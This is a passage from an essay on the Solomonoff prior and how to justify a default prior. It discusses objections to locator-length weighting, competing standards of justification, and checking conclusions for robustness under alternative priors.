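Carlsmith objects that caring about people according to the lengths of their locators is arbitrary partiality. In his example of numbered rooms, it means caring 27 times as much about the man in room 1 as about the man in room 10, so one might give the man in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the other man's arm. Caring this way is coherent, but so is caring more about people with green hats, and the man in room 10 suffers just as much.

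A defender could reply that Garrabrant's weights apply to whole worlds. Caring less about complicated worlds is less obviously unfair than caring less about someone down the corridor. This reply works for finite worlds, where one can count everyone equally. But in a world with infinitely many people, equal weights would again make the totals infinite, so the defender would need to favour some inhabitants over others. The care account also gives no answer to someone who only wants to know where they are.

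### What a default needs

None of these people need to dispute the theorems, including dominance and Putnam's argument. Some relevant mathematical questions are still unsolved, such as whether anyone can define a natural machine and which locators would be short on it. Answering them would show what the Solomonoff prior implies, but not why anyone should adopt it.

The deeper disagreement is about what a justification must achieve. Rathmanner and Hutter want a starting point that suits any reasoner, Howson thinks coherent assumptions are enough, and Schurz wants a guarantee of performance relative to the available alternatives. A prior can meet one of these standards and fail another, and it is hard to imagine a theorem that would show which standard is correct. The dispute over Dr Evil is different because Adlam denies that there is any fact about rational credence for a standard to capture.

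A prior can be a reasonable default even if nobody can show that it is the only right one. It should give some weight to every hypothesis its user takes seriously, and it should limit the errors that come from starting with the wrong assumptions. Users should also check whether their conclusions hold under another prior they find acceptable. Conclusions that rest on plenty of evidence usually hold.

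If the competing hypotheses predict the same observations, the check fails. One can still adopt a convention, such as equal weights or the Solomonoff prior's unequal ones, but the answer then depends on that convention and should be reported with it. Matolcsi prefers not to give an answer in such cases. He uses ordinary probabilities for rain and hyperinflation, but when asked how likely it is that we live in a simulation, he asks what decision depends on the answer.
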